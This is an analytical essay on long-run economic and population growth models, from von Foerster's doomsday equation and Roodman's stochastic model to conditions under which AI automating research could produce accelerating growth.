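The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. According to Rocha (2026), *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, he thought society would develop a "people-stat" that would keep the population within bounds, as a thermostat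 does with temperature.

The table compares the formula with UN figures for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1973 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The 2026 figure is a UN projection reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). For over thirty years, population was ahead of the formula's predictions. Umpleby's 1987 contribution to *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, but soon afterwards it fell behind for good.

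A projected total can look accurate long after the process behind it has changed, and here growth rates showed the change much earlier. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.6% in 1963 and 3% in 1993. Actual growth peaked at just over 2% in 1963, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, and had dropped to about 1.5% by 1993. The two rates crossed in the 1970s, but actual population was by then so far above the formula's that the totals took almost twenty more years to cross.

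The formula also fits the distant past badly. It implies 95 million people in year 1, little more than half the lowest estimate in the Census Bureau's table. The data do not determine the final date either. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes a later study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fixed the date in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050 and let the exponent vary. They got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to 1 to be consistent with a simple hyperbola.

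### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that history consists of a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000), he fitted this model to DeLong's preferred output series, with newer population estimates for prehistory.

The simplest version adds several exponentials together. Suppose one bank account holds $1 million and grows by 0.1% a year, while another holds $1 and grows by 5%. After 200 years the second account is still less than 2% of the total, so the total's growth has barely sped up. After 300 years it is more than half, and the total grows at close to the faster rate. Hanson's modes overtake one another in the same way.

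His preferred version adds a number for each transition that sets how abrupt it is. In this version, farming replaces hunting abruptly, which makes sense because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry then replaces farming very gradually.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Became the largest | Doubling time, preferred version | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
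| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions have an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable numbers, far more than a hyperbola, so it should fit more closely. The simple sum also needs a mode with a doubling time of 58 years that doesn't match any recognised stage of history. Hanson thinks this mode only smooths the change from farming to industry.

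To project the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. In his preferred version of the model, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Applying similar factors to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson suggested that the change could come within a century, if a faster mode is possible.

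The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is misleadingly narrow. It is based on three past accelerations, only two of which were transitions between economic modes. The other was the change from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, to the growth of the human economy. The simple sum fits the same history almost as well, but its doubling times for the next mode range from about 18 days to 4 years. Doubling every four years means growing 19% a year, which is below the 30% that defines explosive growth.

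The projected timing is no more certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as the hunting or farming mode did, the preferred version puts its end in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed by the time Hanson revised the paper. The simple sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if brain growth is used as the guide.

Growth since 2000 has also been slower than the preferred version implies. That version's equation gives about 5% a year in 2000, rising to 5.5% by 2020. World output grew by about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, or a little over 4% with DeLong's allowance for new goods, which Hanson's data include.

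Roodman's more basic objection is that each mode in a sum of exponentials is a function of time alone, which implies that industry was already growing two million years ago and only took a long time to become visible. Hanson also suggests that a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. That is more plausible, but the equation he fitted has no such threshold.

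### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman took the opposite approach and applied one rule to the whole period since 10,000 BCE. Others had already fitted hyperbolas to output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found an almost perfect match between Maddison's figures for the years 1 to 1973 and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, with output quadrupling whenever the time left until that date halves. But such curves don't account for chance, and this fit ends in 1973, just as growth began to slow. Roodman built chance into his model.

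1. Growth depends on how large the economy already is:

   growth of Y = a · Y^B − d + random shock

Roodman models gross world product with a scale effect, B, which measures how strongly growth rises with output, and a steady loss from things wearing out or people forgetting them. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from shocks, and if B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Shocks arrive continuously, and a plague that lowers output this century also lowers growth in the next, because growth depends on output. Roodman finds the values of the model's parameters, including the typical size of a shock, that make the recorded history most probable. He treats each observation as the starting point for the next, and gives the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest because they are so uncertain. He then uses those values to simulate 10,000 alternative histories from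 10,000 BCE and 10,000 futures from 2019.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, for example from 2% to 2.9%. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the futures that start from 2019, with a standard error of eight years. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but the chance that it never happens is only about 1 in 10^69.

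The simulated pasts vary much more. In one of twenty histories that Roodman plots, output takes off before 3000 BCE, while in others it has not taken off by the year 5000. The median takeoff date is 1527.

The equation also has a basis in growth theory. Roodman illustrates it with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four, which raises output to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6. Tripling labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, so output rises from 4 to 36. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that population and technology grow at rates that do not depend on output.

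### How well the model fits

Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is an easy test, because the model was fitted to the same data. For a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before a given date and then checked where the next observation fell in the model's predicted distribution.

Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then included data from the early Industrial Revolution. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so three very high results in a row, followed later by four low ones, are strong evidence against it. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent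 growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies.

The table shows how the results change with the data.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with the earliest figures cut by almost two thirds | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with the earliest figures raised 2.7-fold | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From one million BCE, yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
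| From one million BCE, ten-yearly data after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Large errors in the ancient data hardly matter, because output has grown so much since then that even a threefold error is small by comparison. Recent data matter much more. With data up to 2000, the median projected date was 31 years away. With another 19 years of data, it was still 28 years away, so the projected date had moved 16 years later.

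The reason is that the model uses the economy's size to infer how fast it should be growing, and does not directly use its current growth rate. Without shocks, the time left until infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. If B is 0.55 and the wait is 28 years, the growth rate in 2019 would have to be about 6.5%, nearly twice the actual rate. Using the actual average of 3.7% with the same B would move the date to about 2069. The standard error of eight years covers the uncertainty in the fitted numbers, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong.

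The single equation also leaves out the demographic transition, because it uses one variable, total output, to represent people, machines and knowledge together. When Roodman fitted the model to population alone, the median date at which it reached infinity was 2175. The model fitted income per person badly because income rose so suddenly. In the typical simulation from that fit, income per person reached infinity by 6600 BCE.

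### Garfinkel's case for a single transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no pre-industrial evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks a single change from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well.

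Much of Garfinkel's case is about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for the whole period from 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. Even taken at face value, the figures up to 1700 show no clear acceleration. He used them to estimate the scale effect and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value that implies constant exponential growth. He gives this result little weight because the data are so poor.

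He also looked at archaeological evidence. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and other remains, so the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period roughly indicates population. These records often show separate bursts of growth in different regions, which archaeologists usually connect with the start of intensive farming there. Garfinkel thinks this evidence counts at least weakly against a smooth hyperbola, though he sees about a one-in-three chance that it is useless for this purpose.

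Genetic data were even less helpful because they measure "effective" population size, which reflects genetic diversity. If a group with better farming wiped out and replaced another, the total population could rise while the effective population fell.

Garfinkel also doubts that a single process was at work throughout. He attributes much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 to new crops, land reclamation and wider markets, and much less to better machines. Institutions can also hold back growth regardless of population. South Korea's economy, for example, may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history. If every country before 1700 faced such barriers, removing them could have caused a one-time rise in growth that wasn't part of a long trend.

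### Priors, free parameters and the size of B

In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the estimate for year 1 could easily be wrong by enough to remove any sign of acceleration between the start of farming and 1500. But he argued that without this evidence we should fall back on our prior, meaning how plausible each theory was before we looked at the data, and that the prior favours continuous acceleration.

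The main alternative they discussed was Hanson's three exponentials, which requires a growth rate for each period and a date for each change. Each additional number could be wrong. Even if "three exponentials" as a general idea were as likely as "one accelerating curve", any particular set of three would be less likely than any particular simple curve. Christiano also thinks people take the three-stage theory seriously mainly because the agricultural and industrial revolutions feel like separate events. That impression comes from the same kind of guesswork Garfinkel rejects in the population data.

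He added that growth rose over several centuries after 1500, whereas a switch between two exponentials would be quicker. He also pointed out that the supposed turning points in the radiocarbon evidence come at different times in different places, and that simulations of noisy but continuous growth produce curves that can also be split neatly into two exponentials. People who change how they live may also leave different amounts of datable remains, even if their numbers stay the same.

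In the same discussion, Roodman objected to the hypothesis Garfinkel had chosen to test, that the growth rate is exactly proportional to output (B = 1). Any B above zero makes growth superexponential and, without shocks or losses, takes output to infinity at a finite date, so evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel called this criticism completely valid. He also conceded that he had never said what result would have confirmed the hypothesis, and that he did not consider a single transition much more plausible than noisy hyperbolic growth.

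The point about B is correct, but it does not show that growth was hyperbolic before 1700. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes both exponential growth and acceleration almost as strong as Roodman estimates. The premodern data are too weak to distinguish between them, as all three men more or less agree.

Christiano's simple test shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for year 1. He asks how much population would have grown in the 10,000 years before year 1 at the same rate as between year 1 and 1700. If population rose fivefold over those 1,700 years, it would have risen 13,000-fold before them, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. With the higher estimate of 300 million people in year 1, population only about doubled by 1700, and the test shows no acceleration.

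Roodman's argument about priors is weaker than it first appears. A simple theory deserves the benefit of the doubt where data are missing, but his own tests show that his simple model fails where the data are best, in the nineteenth century and since 1960. He also accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes. The gradual rise after 1500 is evidence against a sudden switch, but not against a transition lasting three hundred years. Part of that rise may also have been a one-off gain from potatoes and maize, which reached Europe, Asia and Africa after 1492.

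Early acceleration may also be hard to see in total output. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on the essay, noted that an invention's effect on growth depends on the size of the industry that uses it. Even a large improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most people worked in farming. So invention could have been accelerating for centuries before output did. Counts of inventions by industry would be a better test than another curve fitted to the same population figures.

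### A newer test on population data

Yakovenko fitted new curves to population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and his results combine the two views. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. The growth rate then rose slowly as population increased. If that pattern had continued, there would be only about 0.8 billion people today. But he finds that the pattern changed around 1693, when his two curves imply that the growth rate jumped from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year. Population then followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030, but after 2000 it grew more slowly than the curve.

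This supports a separate transition around 1700, followed by three centuries of further acceleration. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* also finds that the 1960 formula works best for the first 290 years of industrialisation. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, but Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little to growth until the nineteenth century.

The earlier part of the result is less reliable. Yakovenko's figures before 1800 come from the HYDE database, which Roodman avoided because it fills the gaps between older estimates with interpolated values. A curve fitted to these figures partly reflects the interpolation method, so the smooth growth before 1700 is not independent evidence of what happened.

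More flexible equations do not solve this problem. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (Zaccone, 2025) describes 12,000 years of population growth with one equation that can produce exponential, hyperbolic or levelling-off growth. Because the equation allows for all three, its good fit can't show which process caused the growth.

Yakovenko's forecast repeats the mistake that made the 1960 forecast famous. To keep his curve from reaching infinity, he replaced its end with a rounded peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The UN's count had passed that level by mid-2026, though he used slightly lower World Bank figures. The UN (2024) expects population to keep growing to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

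### What an infinite projection can still tell us

No economy can produce infinite output, so a model that projects it must have left something out. One omission is the time it takes to build and spread inventions. The equations treat growth as continuous, so each new idea immediately raises output everywhere, and that output immediately funds more ideas. A simulation that advances one year at a time projects very large but finite output.

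Energy and natural resources are another omission. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of resources that sunlight slowly renews and production uses up. Output took off as before, then fell rapidly to zero as the resources ran out. He does not offer this as a forecast, partly because the simulated people never change their behaviour as resources become scarce. But the simulation shows that a model can match the long acceleration without predicting infinite output.

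Johansen and Sornette interpret a projection that reaches infinity as a sign that the system is approaching a change of regime. Population growth did change regime, but the formula did not indicate that the change would be a slowdown or that it would happen about sixty years before the projected date.

The projection also makes it hard to average forecasts. If a conventional forecast gets 99% of the weight and Roodman's model 1%, average future output is still infinite, because 1% of infinity is infinity. Roodman takes this as a reason to think extreme outcomes are more likely than a conventional forecast implies. But the infinite average comes from the part of the model that can't be true, so it can't show how much more likely they are. Using medians or probabilities instead of averages avoids the problem.

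Past accelerations may still offer a rough idea of how often growth accelerates, but the answer depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of output. If we count farming and industry as two accelerations in the 12,000 years to 2019, there was one every 6,000 years on average, which implies a chance of less than 2% in any century. Over the same period, world output doubled between 15 and 16 times, or about eight doublings per acceleration. At the recent pace of one doubling every 19 years, the chance of another acceleration within a century is about half.

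Christiano prefers to measure history in doublings of world output, which makes sense if new ideas come from economic activity and not simply from the passage of time. But it also gives more weight to recent history. Output has doubled more than twice since 1973, while growth has slowed.

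## What growth models predict when machines do research

Unlike a curve fitted to past output, a growth model can show what would happen if something other than people began to produce ideas, because it treats research effort as a separate quantity. If AI only makes research effort grow faster, the models predict a higher but steady growth rate. Growth can keep accelerating if people use output to add more researchers, or if AI researchers improve the AI that does the research, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

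### Faster growth in research effort

In a semi-endogenous model, the steady growth rate of A is λ times the growth rate of S, divided by β. The table uses λ = 1 and β = 3, roughly the values for the American economy, and starts with effort growing at 4% a year. AI tools then raise that rate to 10% or 30%. All rates compound continuously.

| Growth of research effort | Growth of A after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Steady rate |
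|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 10% |

Growth of 10% a year would be far faster than any leading economy has sustained, but only a third of the 30% that counts as explosive. For A to grow by 30% a year, research effort would have to grow by 90% a year, doubling about every nine months.

The supply of AI chips has been growing almost that fast, doubling about every ten months for six years. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about a million billion computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. If all the chips were used for research and the stock kept doubling at the same pace, A would grow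 about 28% a year under the formula.

That pace couldn't last while people still did the rest of the work. Spending on information processing equipment is a little under 2% of American GDP, so fewer than six doublings would take it to 100%. Better and cheaper chips would raise the limit but not remove it. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect a temporary burst of rapid progress. They add that rapid progress might continue in practice, because the burst could speed up the invention of machines that do the rest of the work.

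### When output buys researchers

The old feedback loop between people and ideas broke when higher output stopped leading to more births. If machines can do research, higher output can pay for more of them, and they don't need to be raised and educated as people do. Trammell and Korinek work out what happens when machines replace people in research but not in production.

1. People are still essential for making goods, so output is proportional to A · L.
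2. The stock of machines grows in step with output, so research effort S is also proportional to A · L.
3. Putting this into the idea production function gives: growth of A = constant × L^λ · A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates without limit if λ is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 3, λ is far too small. Each doubling of A doubles output and therefore the number of machine researchers, but maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as many researchers as before. With a constant population, growth would still fade away even if machines did all the research.

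With a growing population, automating all research raises the steady growth rate from λ × growth of L ÷ β to λ × growth of L ÷ (β − λ). If the population grows by 1% a year, that is an increase from 0.33% to 0.5%. The gain is so small because human workers still limit how many machines the economy can build.

Automating production has a more dependable effect. Suppose robots can do any job, including building robots. If each robot produces output worth 0.4 of a new robot a year and owners reinvest half of it, the number of robots grows by 20% a year before subtracting wear and tear, even with no new ideas. If A also rises, each robot produces more, and growth becomes superexponential. Wages would make up a shrinking share of income, whether wages themselves rose or fell.

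Land and natural resources would slow this down, though perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek estimate that they earn about 5% of income. If machines and people together earn the other 95%, and machines can replace people, steady output growth is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 20 times the growth of A. Today, with capital earning a third of income, the multiple for output per worker is 1.5. If A grew 1% a year, it would support output growth of 20% a year with such machines, compared with 1.5% per worker today.

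### The condition for hyperbolic growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), gives the conditions for the general case, in which machines do part of the work in both production and research. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, the population is constant and two equations describe the economy:

Y = constant × A · K^α

growth of A = constant × K^ξ · A^(−β)

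The exponent ξ measures how strongly research responds to more machines. If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ. Because people reinvest part of their output, K grows in proportion to Y, and the first equation then makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second equation gives

growth of A = constant × A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

There are three possible outcomes:

- If ξ ÷ (1 − α) is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic.
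- If the two are equal, growth is steady.
- If ξ ÷ (1 − α) is less than β, the growth rate falls towards zero.

If α is one third, ξ is 1 and β is 3, the left side is 1.5, so growth fades. If machines also took over enough of production to raise α to two thirds, the left side would be 3 and growth would hold steady. Any further automation would make growth hyperbolic. If α were 0.95, the left side would be 20, well above any published estimate of β for the whole economy.

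In that last case, 1 − α is land's share of income, θ, and the condition becomes λ > θ × β. This is Kremer's condition for population growth to accelerate before the Industrial Revolution, with machines in place of people. An economy in which machines do everything would be like a Malthusian one, except that machines can multiply much faster than people.

### Would machine researchers face the same β?

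The calculations so far assume that machines have the same returns to research as human researchers have had. Trammell and Korinek suggest several reasons why machines might do better. People have separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system, which might raise λ. A system that can consider many ideas at once might also find combinations that no person could, which would lower β.

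Ekerdt and Wu, whom Trammell and Korinek cite, argue that another reason is a fall in the average ability of researchers as a larger share of people went into research. They estimate that λ ÷ β would have been about 3/5 instead of 1/3 without this decline. AI companies could avoid the decline by running many copies of their best model. With a ratio of 3/5, automating research alone would still not produce accelerating growth, but if population grew by 1% a year, automation would raise steady growth from 0.6% to 1.5% a year.

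But some knowledge comes only from doing things in the world. If researchers need data from factories, hospitals and customers, even a very large number of brilliant virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce that data.

A different objection comes from second-wave models, some of which imply a limit on how fast technology can improve however many researchers there are, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. Automation could then take the economy to that limit sooner but not past it, unless better technology also raised the limit. In other models, firms pay for research because they expect to profit from the result until a competitor improves on it, and that period gets shorter as innovations arrive faster. Aghion, Jones and Jones include a model in which AI speeds up one stage of innovation but makes the other less profitable,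 and so reduces growth overall.

The profit objection seems weaker for research that governments fund or that companies use to improve their own operations. Each objection also depends on a second-wave account being broadly right, and the evidence from single products and from the cost of variety counts against most of those accounts.

### A loop through software, hardware and output

The models described so far have only one kind of technology, but AI research improves the researchers themselves. Better software lets the same chip run more AI workers, and better chip designs let the same money buy more computing. Software and chip design also have much lower values of β than the economy as a whole.

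Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek combine these loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research. Cunningham and colleagues build on the same framework. When λ is 1, growth accelerates without limit if

f_Y + f_S ÷ β_S + f_H ÷ β_H + f_A ÷ ((1 − α) · β_A) > 1

The terms are:

- f_Y, the share of tasks in producing goods and services that AI has taken over from people
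- f_S, f_H and f_A, the same shares in research on software, on computer hardware and on all other technology
- β_S, β_H and β_A, which measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in those three fields
- α, capital's share of income, not counting the AI that replaces workers.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the total capacity of AI workers rises by 1%. That capacity depends on software efficiency, hardware efficiency and spending on chips, so we can trace how the increase affects each.

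1. Software research effort rises by f_S percent. Because ideas get harder to find, software efficiency eventually rises by f_S ÷ β_S percent.
2. In the same way, hardware efficiency rises by f_H ÷ β_H percent.
3. Other technology improves by f_A ÷ β_A percent. Output rises by more than that, because people reinvest part of the gain in machines, and dividing by 1 − α accounts for this.
4. AI also does some of the work of producing goods, which raises output by f_Y percent once investment has caught up.
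5. Higher output pays for proportionally more chips. Adding the gains in software, hardware and output gives the total increase in AI capacity.

If the original 1% leads to a further increase of more than 1%, each round is larger than the last. If it leads to less than 1%, the rounds shrink, and the loop raises the level of technology but does not sustain itself.

The worked cases below use β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and α = 1/3. The β values come from studies of AI software, computer chips and the American economy.

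| Tasks that AI has taken over | Production | Software | Hardware | Other research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% in all four areas | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 17% in software and hardware research | – | 0.17 | 0.85 | – | 1.02 |
| 20% in hardware research only | – | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 100% in software research only | – | 1.00 | – | – | 1.00 |

The exact threshold for automation in all four areas is 13.4%, so 13% falls just short. The thresholds are low largely because of hardware, which contributes two thirds of the sum when all four areas are automated. Chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort that even slight automation of chip research has a large effect in the model. If chipmakers owed part of their progress to ideas from other industries, the true β_H is higher than 0.2, and the thresholds rise.

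The next table shows the share of tasks that AI would have to take over under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | All four areas | Software and hardware research | Hardware research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| β_S = 2 | 14% | 18% | 20% | Not possible |
| β_H = 1 | 29% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| λ = 0.5, same β values | 24% | 33% | 40% | Not possible |

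A higher β_S rules out acceleration from software alone but hardly changes the cases that include hardware. A lower λ makes every research term smaller, but the β values above assume that λ is 1. If λ has always been 0.5 for human researchers, the true β values are half as large, which offsets the smaller research terms and leaves the thresholds unchanged. The thresholds would rise only if AI researchers duplicated one another's work more than people do, which is conceivable when thousands of them are copies of the same model.

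The low thresholds also depend on an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between tasks. In that case, AI can keep raising total research output by doing more and more of the same 13% of tasks. With σ below 1, the remaining human tasks would eventually limit research output, and automating any fixed share of tasks short of 100% would not be enough.

### Why the threshold gives no date

Growth can still be slow when the sum is at or above the threshold. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is steady, at a rate that could be high or low. If it is slightly above 1, growth accelerates, but perhaps over centuries.

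Software on its own makes the simplest example. If AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency reaches infinity after

1 ÷ ((λ − β_S) × starting growth rate)

years, provided that λ is greater than β_S. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over, a continuous growth rate of 110%.

| λ | β_S | Years until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
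| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | Never (steady growth) |

The rows with waits of 9 and 18 years have the same ratio of λ to β_S, so a lower λ can double the wait without changing the threshold. A starting growth rate of 11% would make every wait ten times as long. The condition also leaves out how soon AI will be able to do a given share of the tasks, which is a question about AI rather than economics.

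### Is AI progress already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close AI research is to the threshold beyond which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) tries to measure the same thing.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much AI capability rises with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They set the return to research at 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. Tripling a model's effective computing power has added about 7 points on this index, so each extra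 point must raise effective research effort by about 15% for the product to reach 1.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI sped up engineers was inconclusive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, the productivity gain would be only 9% per point, and the researchers think this is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the loop appears to be getting stronger.

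At 9% a point, the product is about 0.56, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. If it stayed there while human effort and computing kept growing, the loop would still eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) is about 2.3.

The gain per point averaged 9%, but it could also have risen recently. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 30%, the other eight must have tripled it, at 15% a point, to reach a fourfold gain. The survey can't rule this out, so it gives better evidence about the whole period than about the last few months.

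Tadepalli objects that most earlier models simplify research to a single quantity that enough weak researchers can always supply. In those models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between them, so that every task is essential. AI can then improve by becoming capable of more tasks or more efficient at the tasks it already does.

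Growth accelerates only if both the efficiency and the capability of AI improve. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but progress is limited by how fast people finish the rest. If only capability improves, the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow, and the same chips are spread across more and more tasks. The slower of the two improvements determines the long-run result.

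For each one, Tadepalli estimates a return that has to be above 1:

- **Efficiency, 1.07.** The computing power needed for a given result falls by about 60% a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold.
- **Capability, 3.45.** This comes from the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needed people.

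He then draws all the inputs at random from the ranges that published studies support. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws, and he considers that result more reliable.

The capability estimate extends a pattern in 96 test tasks to longer and harder work, so it could be badly wrong. But using the lowest value in his range for how quickly longer tasks become rare, with no other changes, lowers the return only to about 1.4. Assuming instead that tasks can't substitute for one another at all has almost the same effect. The return falls below 1 only if both assumptions hold.

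The efficiency estimate has no such margin. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples every year, compared with Tadepalli's figure of 2.4-fold growth. Using their figure lowers his efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.84, and using his raises their return to research from 1 to 1.28. Both papers' estimates are therefore near 1, but neither can establish whether the return is above or below 1.

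### Efficiency gains that need more computing

A more serious problem is that past efficiency gains may not be possible with fixed computing power. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work both papers use, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work better at larger scales contributed 2,700-fold, leaving only about a 2.6-fold gain that would have appeared at any scale.

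That smaller gain is 9% a year. If only gains of this kind were available once computing stopped growing, Tadepalli's efficiency return would be about 0.1, and software alone would fall far short of sustaining an acceleration. He averages this estimate with three much higher ones.

Cunningham and colleagues show that, in an extreme version, algorithms and computing power would have to improve together. A leap in algorithms would bring no further gains in capability until companies had built the computers to use them. They also offer a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to ever larger computers because they knew such computers were coming. If computing had stayed fixed, researchers might have found other improvements. The historical record can't settle which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout.

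Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could itself be a bottleneck. Loops through output or company revenue would help with both problems by funding more chips, but building factories and power stations takes much longer than changing software.

### How an acceleration would unfold

Most of these models describe growth with a power of A, so any growth that keeps accelerating reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result comes from the choice of equation. Lee's population model, for example, accelerates without reaching infinity.

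His main argument is about what he calls the generation time, the time one round of the feedback loop takes. An AI system has to design a better successor, and someone has to train and deploy it, before the successor can contribute anything. As long as each round takes some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so the total gain is finite however much each round adds. Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds become shorter and shorter, as in an old thought experiment in which AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

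Delays between improvements keep AI capability from reaching infinity, but it can still grow enormously. Suppose capability starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year, with the growth rate rising in proportion to capability. If progress is continuous, capability reaches infinity after one year. If improvements arrive only every three months, it is 3.7 after one year and about 3,200 after two.

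Ord thinks generation times will probably stop falling at some point. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of AI training takes months. Changing the software around a finished model can take seconds, but the gains from doing so probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened generation times, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

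Under Davidson and colleagues' condition, hardware research needs the least automation to set off an acceleration, but these delays make its feedback loop one of the slowest. Software has a fast loop but only just reaches the threshold with full automation. A model that includes both but leaves out the delays can therefore make an acceleration look easier and faster than it would be.

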